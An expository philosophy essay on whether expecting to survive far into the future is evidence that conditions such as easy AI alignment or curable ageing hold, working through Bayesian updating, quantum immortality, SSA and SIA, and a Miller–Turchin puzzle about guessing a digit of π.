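# Whether Expecting to Survive Is Evidence That the Future Is Favourable

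## The question and the tools it needs

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people can infer from facts about their own existence, such as that they are alive, that they live on a habitable planet, or that they are one of some number of observers. Most of it concerns how observers came to be here, but a smaller and stranger part concerns their future. Some people expect to be alive far in the future, which usually requires favourable conditions, such as medicine that halts ageing or artificial intelligence that is easy to make safe. The question is whether these people should therefore raise their credence (subjective probability) that the world has such conditions.

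Suppose Ada, who is forty, feels sure that she will be alive in 500 years. Let F be the favourable state, in which medicine can stop ageing and will do so in time for her, and let S be her survival to that date. A well-read stranger with no opinion about Ada looks at today's laboratory evidence and gives F a probability of 10%. If F is true, Ada has perhaps an even chance of surviving, since accidents and wars could still kill her. If F is false, her chance is, say, one in 10,000. Should Ada give F a higher probability than the stranger does?

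### Supposing, learning and expecting

If Ada is alive in 500 years, how likely is it that medicine learned to stop ageing? On the stranger's numbers, the probability that F is true and she survives is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability that F is false and she survives is 0.90 × 0.0001 = 0.00009. The first is 99.8% of the total, so P(F given S), the credence in F on the supposition of S, is 99.8%. It is high because F is defined as a fact that makes long survival likely, and it would be just as high for somebody who fully expects to die at eighty.

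Ada learns S at a particular time, such as when she looks at a calendar five centuries from now, or when a messenger she has excellent reason to trust tells her today. The standard rule for updating is conditioning. When she learns S, she replaces her credence in F with her earlier conditional credence P(F given S), so her credence in F rises from 10% to 99.8%.

An everyday case shows the machinery at a more comfortable size. You wonder whether your neighbour is at home. From her habits you put it at one in four, which is your prior, the credence you hold before the evidence arrives. Then you see a light in her kitchen. When she is at home the light is on 80% of the time; when she is away a timer switches it on 20% of the time. Divide the first figure by the second and you have the Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true over its probability if the hypothesis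 is false. Here it is 4. Bayes' theorem takes its simplest form in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Your odds were 1 to 3, so they become 4 to 3, and your credence that she is at home rises from 25% to about 57%. If the timer had also kept the light on 80% of the time, the factor would have been 1 and seeing the light would not have changed your credence. Ada's case has the same form but a much larger Bayes factor. Hers is 0.5 divided by 0.0001, or 5,000, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 5,000 to 9.

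But no messenger has told Ada that S is true. She only expects it, perhaps because of optimism about medicine, her temperament or a theory of physics. Her expectation also conflicts with the other figures, which together imply that her chance of surviving is about 5%. If she accepts those figures but is still sure of S, she has to resolve the conflict. She can stop being sure. She can treat her certainty as though she had learned S, and raise the probability of F to 99.8%. Or she can leave it at 10% and maintain that she will survive either way, through medicine if F is true and through extraordinary luck if it is false. Turchin and Miller (2025) examine a similar case, in which a person believes both that she is bound to survive and that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. They conclude that to estimate her most likely cause of survival, she must reject simple Bayesian reasoning or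 go beyond it.

### What a net cannot catch

The probability of a piece of evidence depends on how it was collected. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to systematise the subject, opens *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* with an example he credits to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. You catch a hundred fish in a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. If the net takes fish at random, the catch is powerful evidence that the pond has no small fish, because if half the fish were small, the chance of catching a hundred large ones in a row would be less than one in 10^30. If small fish slip through the holes, the net catches only large fish whether or not the pond has small ones, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the catch is not evidence either way.

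An observation selection effect is a selection effect that arises because evidence can be observed only where an observer exists. Bostrom's example is the finding that intelligent life evolved on Earth. Anyone who asks how common such life is must come from a planet where it arose, so the finding is equally probable whether intelligent life is common or rare. It is therefore not evidence that such life arises easily on planets like Earth. Bostrom adds that this reasoning holds only if intelligent life was likely to arise somewhere on both hypotheses. The existence of an observer does count against a theory on which the whole cosmos would probably have contained none.

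The physicist Brandon Carter named this line of thought the anthropic principle in 1974. Azhar and Linnemann (2024), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, read it modestly, as a warning to beware of selection effects. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further, denying that observers are special and arguing that the same inference applies to any entities subject to uncertain selection. Survival is an obvious candidate for a selection effect, since only survivors look back on a danger. One well-known claim, the anthropic shadow, is that this leads people to underestimate the rate of past catastrophes.

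### Branching worlds and very large ones

Ada might have taken her certainty from physics. For many measurements, quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of the results. A physicist who measures a particle's spin, for example, may find it up or down, each with probability one half. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett pioneered in 1957, both results occur. The world divides into a branch where the physicist sees up and a branch where she sees down. The result looks random to her because each version of her sees only her own branch. Every branch has an amplitude, a number that comes from the theory's equations, and the squared size of the amplitude is the branch weight, sometimes called measure. Branch weight plays the role of probability, so an outcome that would ordinarily be given a one in a hundred chance occurs in a branch with a hundredth of the total weight.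 On this interpretation, that branch is as real as the branches with more weight.

The preprint *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* recounts an argument by the physicist Euan Squires, who imagined a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement decides whether the player dies instantly. After a round, the player is dead in one branch and alive in the other. Assuming there is no afterlife, nobody experiences being the dead player, so the player should always expect to find herself alive. After ten rounds at even odds, the branch in which she survives has 1/1,024 of the original weight, but on this reasoning she should have expected all along to be in it. Quantum immortality applies the same reasoning to every danger. It holds that if all quantum outcomes occur in branching worlds, one should always expect to experience surviving.

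The preprint uses "immortalist" for someone who accepts that conclusion, and gives the physicist Max Tegmark as its example. A "mortalist" accepts many worlds but rejects the conclusion, as Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace do. Mortalists think the player is in the same position as she would be in a single world governed by chance, and should expect to die. Who is right depends heavily on what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one.

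In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) treats quantum immortality as one form of a broader idea. He argues that a human brain can be in only a finite number of states because it contains a finite number of atoms. In a large and varied enough universe, every such state recurs, so whenever a person dies, a copy of her somewhere, with the same memories, survives. Turchin cites Tegmark's estimate that the nearest exact copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away. Turchin calls this big world immortality, also known as large-universe immortality, and it does not require quantum branching.

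Both versions require that the copies or branches exist, and that the continued existence of one of them is enough for one's own continued existence. Whether the second condition is met can differ between the versions, depending on what a person is. If a person is just a pattern of information, a distant copy will do as well as a branch. If she needs an unbroken causal chain from one conscious moment to the next, a branch that grows out of her present state can still qualify, but a distant copy cannot, however exact it is. Turchin warns that if the idea is true, a suicide attempt would probably leave the person alive and injured, and he counts the idea among the strongest arguments against suicide.

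### Counting the people you might be

If a theory implies many observers and its rival implies few, is your own existence evidence for the first? The two standard answers to this question give different results in a simple case. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, in room 1. On tails it creates 1,000 people, in identical rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number. How likely is it that the coin fell tails?

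Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in a chosen reference class, the set of observers among whom you might count yourself. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) explains that you first give each possible world the probability an outsider would give it, then divide that probability evenly among the observers in that world. An outsider would give tails, the world with the larger population, a probability of 1/2, so your credence in tails stays at 1/2.

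Under the self-indication assumption, or SIA, each hypothesis gets extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains who could be you. Tails contains 1,000 of them and heads contains one. Odds that began even become 1,000 to 1, and your credence in tails is 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. (Definitions vary a little. Armstrong has you reason as if randomly selected from all the observers there might be, which, as he points out, is what Bostrom gets by combining SIA with SSA.)

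Then you see that the number on your door is 1. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had a one in a thousand chance if it landed tails, so the Bayes factor is 1,000 in favour of heads, whichever assumption you started from. A follower of SSA goes from 1/2 to 1/1001 credence in tails, while a follower of SIA goes from 1000/1001 to 1/2. Ken Olum works through a version with ten people or 1,000 in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. Someone who uses SSA and finds herself in one of the first ten rooms ends up 99% confident of the small population, whereas Olum, who defends SIA, ends at even odds. The doomsday argument is the same SSA calculation with birth order instead of room numbers, on which being born early in human history is evidence that human history will be short. Bostrom considers a smaller version, with one person or two, in *Thought Experiments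 Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, and rejects SIA.

Reasoning about observers sometimes requires a unit smaller than a whole person. In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom defines an observer-moment as a brief time-segment of an observer, and says each one should reason as if it were a random sample from the observer-moments in its reference class. His example is a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any point he should give credence 2/3 to being in the first room, since two thirds of his observer-moments occur there. Turchin defines a person as immortal if every one of their observer-moments is followed by another.

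The best-known puzzle about observer-moments is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin fell tails, they also give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the rules, and the puzzle is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. Halfers say 1/2, because she was already certain on Sunday that she would wake, so waking tells her nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because she cannot tell whether this is the heads Monday, the tails Monday or the tails Tuesday, and only one of the three goes with heads. Repeating the experiment does not settle the matter, because heads comes up in half of the weeks and in a third of the awakenings, and the two camps disagree about which fraction matters. According to Armstrong, SSA yields the halfer's answer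 and SIA the thirder's. If the experimenters then tell Beauty that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if she is a halfer who uses SSA, and from 1/3 to 1/2 if she is a thirder. The debate has gone on for more than twenty years, and Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, tries to end it in the thirders' favour. The puzzle bears on Ada's case because tails gives one person more waking moments, as a long life does.

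### The rival positions

One answer to Ada is that her case is an ordinary update. If she is certain of surviving, she should rule out every case in which she dies and rescale the probabilities of all the remaining cases by the same factor. This raises F sharply. The same rule would let her forecast an unknown digit of π if her survival depended on that digit.

A second position keeps F at 10%. It takes the weight each hypothesis gives to deaths and moves it to the survivors under the same hypothesis, so Ada expects that in an unfavourable world she would live by luck.

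Under Turchin's proposal of timeline selection, Ada is a draw from whole lifetimes, weighted by their length, and she does not later correct for being only forty.

Others look for futures that would contain people in Ada's present position, for instance as simulations or later lives, and count those people among the ones she might now be. Jäger argues along these lines in *Immortal Beauty* that a thirder can have surprisingly strong evidence for her own reincarnation.

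On the last position, expecting to survive is not evidence at all. Ada derives her credence in S from her credence in F, so her credence in S gives her no independent reason to raise her credence in F.

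## The case that expecting to survive is an ordinary update

Ada's figures were invented, so if they lead to an odd result, it is hard to tell whether the reasoning or the figures are wrong. *Quantum Immortality*, a 2024 forum post by Miller and Turchin, presents a puzzle in which every probability is clear. James Miller, an economist, devised the puzzle, and Turchin wrote most of the discussion of possible solutions.

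A man who does not know the tenth digit of π guesses it before going to sleep. During the night seven coins fall, and quantum events determine how each one lands. If his guess is right, he lives however the coins land. If it is wrong, he dies in his sleep unless all seven land heads. He believes in quantum immortality, so he is confident that he will wake up. Should he expect to survive because his guess was right, or because all seven coins landed heads?

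### The digit and the coins

The chance that he has guessed right is 1 in 10, and a right guess guarantees that he survives. The chance of seven heads is 1/2 multiplied by itself seven times, or 1/128, and after a wrong guess nothing else can save him. So:

P(right guess and he survives) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

P(wrong guess and he survives) = 0.9 × 1/128 ≈ 0.007

P(S) = 0.1 + 0.9/128 ≈ 0.107

He has a 10.7% chance of surviving the night, and 10 percentage points of that come from guessing right. The probability that he guessed right, given that he survives (S), is therefore 0.1/0.107, or 93.4%. Equivalently, waking up has a Bayes factor of 1/(1/128) = 128 in favour of a right guess, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 128:9.

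This is a standard update for a man who had doubted that he would wake. He wakes, learns S, and raises his credence in his guess from 10% to 93.4%. If he then looks at the coins and finds seven heads, he should go back to 10%, because with seven heads he would have survived whatever he guessed. If he finds even one tail, he knows he guessed right.

The problem is that he is already sure of S when he gets into bed the evening before, and S makes it very probable that his guess is right. So it seems that he should go to sleep 93.4% confident of a digit he picked arbitrarily. There is a good deal to be said for this conclusion, although Miller and Turchin think it looks like nonsense.

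### Who is right among the survivors

One commenter under the post proposes an experiment to check both figures. In it, 12,800 people play. If somebody checks their guesses at bedtime, about 1,280 of them, or 10%, are right. If nobody checks until morning, all 1,280 who guessed right wake up. So do 90 of the 11,520 who guessed wrong, because one in 128 is lucky with the coins. Other people then check the guesses of the 1,370 survivors and find that 1,280, or 93.4%, are right.

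The commenter concludes that the probability jumps at the moment of waking, and that we have to accept the jump because anyone could verify it. But the immortalist needs a higher probability at bedtime, when the commenter's figure is still 10%. The experiment establishes a fact about survivors, and he has to add that he is bound to be one of them. He thinks he is going to be one of the 1,370 players out of 12,800 who survive the night, and he knows nothing that distinguishes him from the other survivors. If he is entitled to think so, 93.4% is the natural figure for him at bedtime too.

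Turchin reaches a similar result in the discussion by imagining ten otherwise identical people who each guess a different digit, so that one of them must be right. He compares a 1/10 chance of surviving through the guess with roughly 10/128 through the coins, and infers that a survivor most likely guessed correctly. These figures are not quite comparable, because 1/10 is the chance for a single player and 10/128 is a total for all ten. Across all ten people, the expected number of survivors is one from the right guess and 9/128, or about 0.07, from the coins. The chance that a survivor guessed correctly is therefore 93.4%, as before, which is a much wider margin than Turchin's figures give.

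### What a truthful genie would change

Christopher King, another commenter, argues that the update needs no special theory of observers. King supposes that you trade on a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens. You ask a genie whether you will become immortal, and he says yes. King asks whether you would now buy shares in a war over Taiwan. The war example comes from Miller and Turchin's post, where they suggest that such a war would cause a shortage of computer chips and so slow down a technology that might otherwise kill you.

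Suppose the market price implies a 10% chance of the war, and you think your chance of surviving is 30% if it happens and 10% if it does not. The genie's answer has a Bayes factor of 3, which raises your odds on the war from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. You should therefore pay up to 25 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the war happens. The genie's answer is evidence about whatever the future depends on, even if he does not cause the war. King holds that believing in quantum immortality amounts to the same update. If you would buy after the genie promised you immortality, you should also buy after he told you that quantum immortality is true, unless the price already reflects it.

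If the genie truthfully tells the sleeper "you will survive" before he shuts his eyes, the sleeper should be 93.4% confident of his guess about the digit of π. It isn't mysterious that he can learn about π this way, because the genie knows who will live, and that depends on the digit. Although the digit is a mathematical fact that could not have been otherwise, the sleeper did not know it, so the genie's statement can still give him strong evidence about it.

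If you give S a probability of 1, your credence in F must equal your credence in F given S, because you give no probability to cases in which F is true and you die. In the puzzle, F is the right guess, so the sleeper cannot consistently be certain of waking, think a right guess is 93.4% likely if he wakes, and still think it is only 10% likely. If he keeps both the certainty and the 10%, he must give up the 93.4%.

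This seems to me the best argument for the ordinary update, but it is only as good as the certainty it starts from. A truthful genie's yes is strong evidence because he would have said no to nearly everybody who guessed wrong. It is far from obvious that a theory of physics can provide evidence that strong.

Turchin called the genie a good summary, but doubted that a simple update could show that one is likelier to have been born into a world where alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) is easy. King asked why not, and wrote out Bayes' theorem:

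P(F given S) = P(F) × P(S given F) / P(S)

For the sleeper that is 0.1 × 1 / 0.107. Turchin replied that people normally have to update a second time, on their present age and on the fact that the life-saving technologies do not exist yet, and that this undoes the gain. It does so only if the original figures left those facts out. Ada's 50% chance of surviving if F is true was already the chance for a woman of forty in a world that cannot yet stop ageing, so she does not need to update again.

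### Borrowing tomorrow's credence

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984, in "Belief and the Will", that seems to give the same result without a genie. It goes by the name of Reflection, and it requires your present credences to agree with the ones you expect to hold later:

P now (A, given that P later (A) = r) = r

If you know that you will be 80% confident of rain after you see this evening's forecast, you should be 80% confident now. The sleeper knows that when he sits up in the morning he will be 93.4% confident in his guess. By Reflection, he should be 93.4% confident in it tonight.

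Critics soon found cases where the principle fails. Someone who knows that after four drinks she will feel sure of driving home safely should not feel sure of it now, so the later credence must come from true evidence and reasoning she trusts today. She must also not lose information in between, because someone who will have forgotten by next year what she ate for lunch should not be unsure of it this afternoon. The sleeper meets both conditions. A third condition is easy to overlook because it nearly always holds. She must have some later credence in every case she now thinks possible.

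The arithmetic shows why this matters. Your present credence is the average of the later credences it might turn into, each weighted by its chance. For the guess at π:

0.107 × 93.4% + 0.893 × 0% = 10%

The average includes 0% because everyone who dies guessed wrong. No sleeper ever holds that credence, since he would be dead. If he considers only the credences he might one day hold, he finds only 93.4% and mistakes one part of the average for the whole. Suppose a friend who knows everything he knows sits by his bed. In the morning she will either find him alive and become 93.4% confident that he guessed right, or find him dead and know that he guessed wrong. Reflection applies to her without difficulty, and it sets her credence tonight at 10%. If he may die, he has no more reason than she does to start from 93.4%.

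The immortalist can reply that the condition does hold for him, because he is certain to wake. But then he will learn nothing new by waking, so his credence in the morning will be the same as tonight's, whatever that is. A credence of 10% at both times satisfies Reflection just as well as 93.4% at both times. To get the higher figure, he has to return to the 1,370 survivors and argue that he should count himself as one of them.

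### Doomers and theories of ageing

Miller and Turchin meant the puzzle to model a real state of mind, that of what they call an AI doomer, someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Suppose a doomer sees two ways she could survive. She gives a 10% chance to being wrong about the danger and a 1/128 chance to humanity getting extremely lucky. Only the luck depends on quantum chance. These are the sleeper's numbers, so the result is the same. If she survives, the probability that she was wrong about AI is 93.4%. If she is also certain that she will survive, she should conclude tonight that AI is probably not so dangerous, even though she has learned nothing about AI.

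The table sets this beside some variations. The figures in the last three rows are illustrative.

| Case | Credence in F | Chance of S if F is true | Chance of S if F is false | P(S) | P(F given S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guess at π is right | 10% | 100% | 0.78% | 10.7% | 93.4% |
| The doomer is wrong | 10% | 100% | 0.78% | 10.7% | 93.4% |
| A more convinced doomer is wrong | 1% | 100% | 0.78% | 1.8% | 56.4% |
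| The doomer is wrong, but could also survive alone | 10% | 100% | 1.78% | 11.6% | 86.2% |
| Ageing is a single programme | 10% | 50% | 0.39% | 5.4% | 93.4% |

Even a doomer who starts out 99% sure that she is right will think, after surviving, that she is more likely wrong. Luck would be the likelier explanation of her survival only if she had started out giving herself less than about a 0.8% chance of being wrong.

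The fourth row allows for the difference between humanity's survival and hers. *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk*, a follow-up post of October 2025, lists ways one person might outlast a catastrophe. For example, an AI might keep her for experiments or for some future bargain with aliens, or she might become part of the AI. Some of these are much worse than dying. If they add one percentage point to her chance of surviving in a world where the doomers are right, the answer falls to 86.2%. The more such routes she believes in, the weaker her survival is as evidence that AI is safe.

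Survival can be evidence that alignment is easy even though the difficulty of alignment is not a chance event, just as the genie's answer was evidence about a digit of π. In a discussion that the forum user embee started, one participant objects that survival could show that a nuclear war or some other collapse had held AI back, but not that alignment was easy, because easy alignment would be a logical fact and, if true, would not be true for anthropic reasons. The participant is right that nobody's survival makes alignment easy, but survival doesn't have to cause a fact to be evidence for it. The same participant allows that stumbling on an approach to AI for which alignment is easy would be a matter of history, and could have gone otherwise.

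Miller and Turchin point to a different contrast between π and alignment. In a large enough universe, people just like the sleeper are guessing at other digits, and some of them always guess right, whereas if alignment is hard, it is hard for every civilisation. They compare the doomer's update to the SIA follower's inference, on waking in one of the numbered rooms, that the coin fell tails. One complication is that the history of AI would have gone differently in a world where alignment is easy, so the survivors there would have read different news and would not be exact copies of the doomer. Miller and Turchin answer that what she happens to know about AI is not part of her identity, except perhaps for a scientist who has built her life around one approach.

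Miller and Turchin also apply the argument to ageing. One theory holds that ageing is a single programme written by evolution, which medicine could stop by finding how to switch it off. Another holds that ageing consists of many separate mechanisms that evolution has synchronised, which would make it extremely difficult to fight. By the same logic, someone who is sure she will live for many centuries should favour the single programme, because medicine would then be more likely to defeat ageing in her lifetime. Miller and Turchin give no numbers for this case. The last row of the table assumes that her chance of living that long is one in two if ageing is a single programme and one in 256 if it is not. Both figures are half the sleeper's, so their ratio is still 128 and the probability of the single programme is also 93.4%.

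The update applies to more than one unknown. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind*, a 2023 post by King, notes that there are more survivors where fewer things need to go right. A person who expects to live for 10,000 years needs AI to spare her and medicine to keep her young, so she should raise her credence in both. She should also think it more likely that biological weapons are hard to make and that civilisations cooperate well. Turchin extends this reasoning to every unknown factor. If all of them favour her survival, she should find herself remarkably well placed to live forever, which he calls "transcendental advantage". He grants that this may sound absurd, and that some of the apparent confirmations have more ordinary explanations, since people who think about immortality are likely to live at a time when life-extension research is under way. Even if the world does favour her survival,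 it may still be terrible to live in.

### Three ways out

Miller and Turchin see three ways to handle the puzzle: give up estimating the probabilities, accept the result, or accept what they call a future anthropic shadow.

Accepting the result means accepting that the sleeper has learned a digit of π by going to bed under threat of death. He can get as close to certainty as he likes by adding coins. With ten coins instead of seven, his confidence rises to 99.1%. If he has to guess a six-digit code, and forty coins must all land heads for him to survive a wrong guess, he can be more than 99.9999% sure of a code he made up, and he could have been just as sure of any other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used a similar experiment with π to argue that anthropic reasoning in general is inconsistent. In *The Anthropic Trilemma* he discusses a related trick, in which a person tries to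 control what he will experience by creating many copies of himself and merging them later. He describes accepting that this works as believing in "anthropic psychic powers".

A defender of the update can say that the threat does not alter the digit, and that a man who knew he would survive would also know a good deal about π. This is true, but it is then implausible that he knows he will survive. If all 12,800 players go to bed 93.4% confident, only 1,280 of them are right. They would be badly overconfident by any ordinary standard, and only those who wake up would be in a position to think otherwise.

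A commenter under the post points out another odd consequence. If the man has not yet decided whether to play, his certainty of being alive tomorrow is also evidence about what he will decide. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to play or to stay up reading. Staying up is safe, while playing leaves him a 10.7% chance of survival, so given that he is alive tomorrow, the probability that he played is only 9.7%. He can apparently conclude, before deciding, that he will probably not play.

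Giving up on the probabilities also has a drawback, because a doomer planning for a future in which she is alive needs some idea of what that future will be like. Turchin and Miller, in their journal article, mention investing and managing one's reputation as decisions that could depend on this. The remaining option is the future anthropic shadow, the idea that events that will help her survive may already be visible, such as rising tension over Taiwan or progress in life extension. Miller and Turchin say that this gives much the same predictions as accepting the result, but interprets them differently. In their later discussion they restrict it to events that could go either way, which would include the coins but not the digit. They take it seriously largely because they find the alternatives so unsatisfactory.

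An argument by elimination needs a complete list of separate options, but Miller and Turchin combine "just ignore QI" and giving up on probabilities in one entry. A man who drops quantum immortality can keep all his probabilities. One commenter makes this point but miscalculates the chance of surviving as 0.08%, by multiplying 1/128 by 1/10. That is the chance of both guessing right and getting seven heads, when either would be enough to survive. If the sleeper no longer takes his survival for granted, he has a 10% chance of having guessed right and a 10.7% chance of waking up. If he does wake up, he can then be 93.4% sure that he guessed right.

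## The case that survival would come from luck and not from a favourable world

The sleeper's guess at the tenth digit of π is right or wrong before he goes to bed. On the many-worlds view, he splits overnight into branches where the coins land differently, but the digit and his guess are the same in all of them. So quantum immortality might give him a reason to expect seven heads, since he lives on in the branch where that happens, but not a reason to expect that he guessed right, because if he guessed wrong, he is wrong in every branch. Miller and Turchin present this as the other half of their puzzle.

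Turchin argues that the guess has a 90% chance of being wrong, in which case only seven heads can save the sleeper. Seven heads would normally be unlikely, but quantum immortality guarantees that the sleeper will survive, which raises the probability of seven heads to 1 if the guess is wrong. The sleeper should therefore keep his credence in the guess at 10% and expect the coins to save him.

This rule, which moves the weight of each hypothesis's deaths to its own survivors, is rescaling within each hypothesis. The ordinary update, which rescales all the survivors together, is conditioning across hypotheses. The two rules start from the same figures:

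| What happens in the night | Before he sleeps | Conditioning across hypotheses | Rescaling within each hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess, seven heads | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| Right guess, at least one tail | 9.92% | 92.7% | 9.92% |
| Wrong guess, seven heads | 0.70% | 6.6% | 90% |
| Wrong guess, at least one tail (he dies) | 89.30% | 0% | 0% |

The disagreement about the coins is as large as the one about π. Someone who conditions across hypotheses gives seven heads a probability of 7.3%, while someone who rescales within each hypothesis gives it 90.1%. A doomer who rescales within each hypothesis stays 90% confident that advanced AI is deadly, and expects to live because humanity gets extremely lucky. By the same rule, Ada leaves F at 10% and is 90% confident that she will reach the age of 540 without the medicine.

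### Where the factor of 128 came from

The best argument for this view is that the sleeper is not entitled to the Bayes factor of 128 that the ordinary update gets from waking up. That factor assumes a 1/128 chance of surviving a wrong guess, which is the chance for somebody who can die. The sleeper believes that he cannot die, or at least that he will never find himself dead. If so, he survives a wrong guess with probability 1, so the factor is 1 and his odds stay at 1 to 9. To get the 128, he would have to treat his survival as certain when he describes his evidence but as doubtful when he weighs it. His evidence is like that of Eddington's fisherman, whose net would have brought up only large fish whatever the pond contained.

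*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* supports this with a different argument. Suppose a person is just a chain of psychological continuity, and death follows the branching at once. Afterwards only the survivor can say "I", so "I am on the survivor's branch" is a tautology. An ordinary measurement is different, because a physicist who sees spin up could have found herself seeing spin down. The preprint uses this point to discuss whether survival confirms many worlds, but it also applies to π, because a tautology is true whether the guess was right or wrong and so is not evidence for either.

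Even a modest belief in the guarantee greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the sleeper gives quantum immortality a probability of 10%, independently of his guess, and otherwise accepts the usual odds. His chance of surviving a wrong guess is then 0.1 + 0.9/128, or 10.7%. On waking, he should be 50.9% confident of his digit instead of 93.4%.

King's truthful genie, which looked like the best support for the ordinary update, supports it only if the genie has looked at tomorrow and reports what he saw there. His "yes" justified an update by a factor of 128 only because he would have said "no" to 127 out of every 128 people who guessed wrong. Quantum immortality, as the sleeper understands it, implies that everyone will live on in some branch, whatever tomorrow is like. If a genie tells all 12,800 players that they will live, and means only this, no player learns anything about π.

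The consistency argument doesn't help the defender either, since someone who rescales within each hypothesis gives up the 93.4% and is perfectly consistent.

That leaves the count of survivors, which is harder to dismiss. In a single world governed by chance, 93.4% of the players who wake guessed right. In branching worlds, all 12,800 players wake in at least one branch. If you count players who have a survivor, 10% of them guessed right, but if you count survivors by branch weight, the figure is 93.4% again. The believer in luck has to count players who have a survivor, and this makes him disagree with the friend who sat by his bed. She could have found him dead, so finding him alive makes her 93.4% confident that he guessed right, while he stays at 10%. They have the same facts, and discussing them won't bring them to agree. Before they look at the coins, she gives a probability of 92.7%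 to at least one tail, and he gives it 9.9%.

If they repeated this with many sleepers, the friends who found someone alive would predict the coins far better than the people they found. The sleeper can reply that his guess is either right in all his branches or wrong in all of them. If it is wrong, every version of him that wakes will see seven heads, and if it is right, nearly all of them will see at least one tail. That is true, but it doesn't explain why his friend is wrong to treat him like any other survivor. The equal-likelihood argument shows that someone certain of surviving gets no evidence from it, but the disagreement at breakfast is a reason to question that certainty.

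### Moving probability to the nearest world

The luck view can look like an ad hoc device for keeping π out of trouble, yet philosophers have long known a rule of much the same shape. David Lewis introduced it in 1976, in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities*, under the name of imaging. When you learn A, each world in which A is false gives its whole probability to the nearest world in which A is true:

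P after imaging on A (w) = the sum of P(w′) over every world w′ whose nearest A-world is w

A world where A is already true counts as its own nearest A-world and keeps what it had.

Cozic's *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty* illustrates the difference between conditioning and imaging with a basket of fruit. You know that the basket contains an apple, a banana or both, and you give each possibility a probability of 1/3. Then you learn that it contains no banana. If you condition, you become certain that it contains an apple. If you use imaging, the probability of the apple-and-banana world moves to the world with only an apple, and the probability of the banana-only world moves to the world with an empty basket. You end up with a probability of 2/3 that the basket contains an apple and 1/3 that it is empty, although you had ruled out an empty basket at the start.

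Cozic applies imaging to Sleeping Beauty. A halfer who uses conditioning raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. If she uses imaging instead, the probability of tails and Tuesday moves to tails and Monday, which seems to be the nearest Monday world. Tails therefore keeps all its probability, as the wrong guess does in the sleeper's case, and heads stays at 1/2.

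Cozic does not discuss quantum immortality, and Miller and Turchin do not mention imaging, so the comparison is only an observation. In some worlds the sleeper guesses wrong, at least one coin lands tails and he dies. If the nearest world to each of these in which he survives has the same guess and seven heads, imaging on S gives exactly the same result as the luck view. But a world where he guessed the right digit may be nearer, because it differs by a single thought, while a world with seven heads may differ by as many as seven coins. In that case the whole 89.3% probability of the worlds in which he dies moves to right guesses, and his credence in his digit rises to 99.3%, higher than the ordinary update ever put it. Someone who holds the luck view will reply that at bedtime the guess is already in the past and the coin tosses are not. But he assumed this from the start, and imaging adds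 no argument for it.

Cozic offers some guidance on when to use each rule, based on a distinction that Katsuno and Mendelzon drew in 1992. You might learn more about a situation that has stayed the same ("there is no banana in the basket"), or you might learn that the situation has changed ("any banana that was in the basket is gone"). According to Cozic, who relies on a formal result by Walliser and Zwirn, conditioning suits the first kind of message and imaging suits the second.

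By that test, the sleeper should use imaging if he learns that somebody will turn tails into heads during the night whenever his life depends on it. Many worlds contains no such helper, although people sometimes talk about quantum immortality as though it did. The coins fall as they would have anyway, the branch with seven heads keeps its 1/128 of the weight, and the only change is which branches have someone awake in them. This sounds more like a fact about an unchanged situation. The luck view therefore has to rest on the equal-likelihood argument, and imaging only describes how the probabilities are assigned on that view.

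### Counting him once he is awake

The two assumptions about observers from the opening section, SSA and SIA, produce the same split. The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* says they can disagree only when the remaining hypotheses have different populations. In the sleeper's case the populations differ if branch weight counts as population. Seven coins can land in 128 equally weighted ways, and he wakes in all of them after a right guess but in only one after a wrong guess.

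If his reference class under SSA contains only versions of him who have woken, a random member is sure to be awake and alive whichever hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and his credence in the guess stays at 10%, as the luck view implies.

Now let the class also contain the evening before, with one observer-moment for each of the 128 units of weight. A right guess gives 128 evenings and 128 mornings, so half of his observer-moments are mornings. A wrong guess gives 128 evenings and a single morning, so only one in 129 is. Finding that it is morning, he calculates:

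right guess: 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05

wrong guess: 0.9 × 1/129 ≈ 0.00698

The first is 87.8% of the total. With ten earlier observer-moments per unit instead of one, the answer is 92.8%, and with a whole lifetime of them it is very close to 93.4%. So SSA yields 10% only if he excludes every earlier moment of his own life from the reference class, which is an odd exclusion given that he clearly remembers last night.

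Under SIA the reference class makes no difference. The right guess gets 0.1 × 128 and the wrong guess 0.9 × 1, which again gives 93.4%. The same sums can be done for the evening before, when he knows that he has not yet slept:

| Assumption | Credence in the guess at bedtime | Credence after waking |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, waking survivors only | No answer | 10% |
| SSA, with one earlier observer-moment | 5.3% | 87.8% |
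| SIA | 10% | 93.4% |

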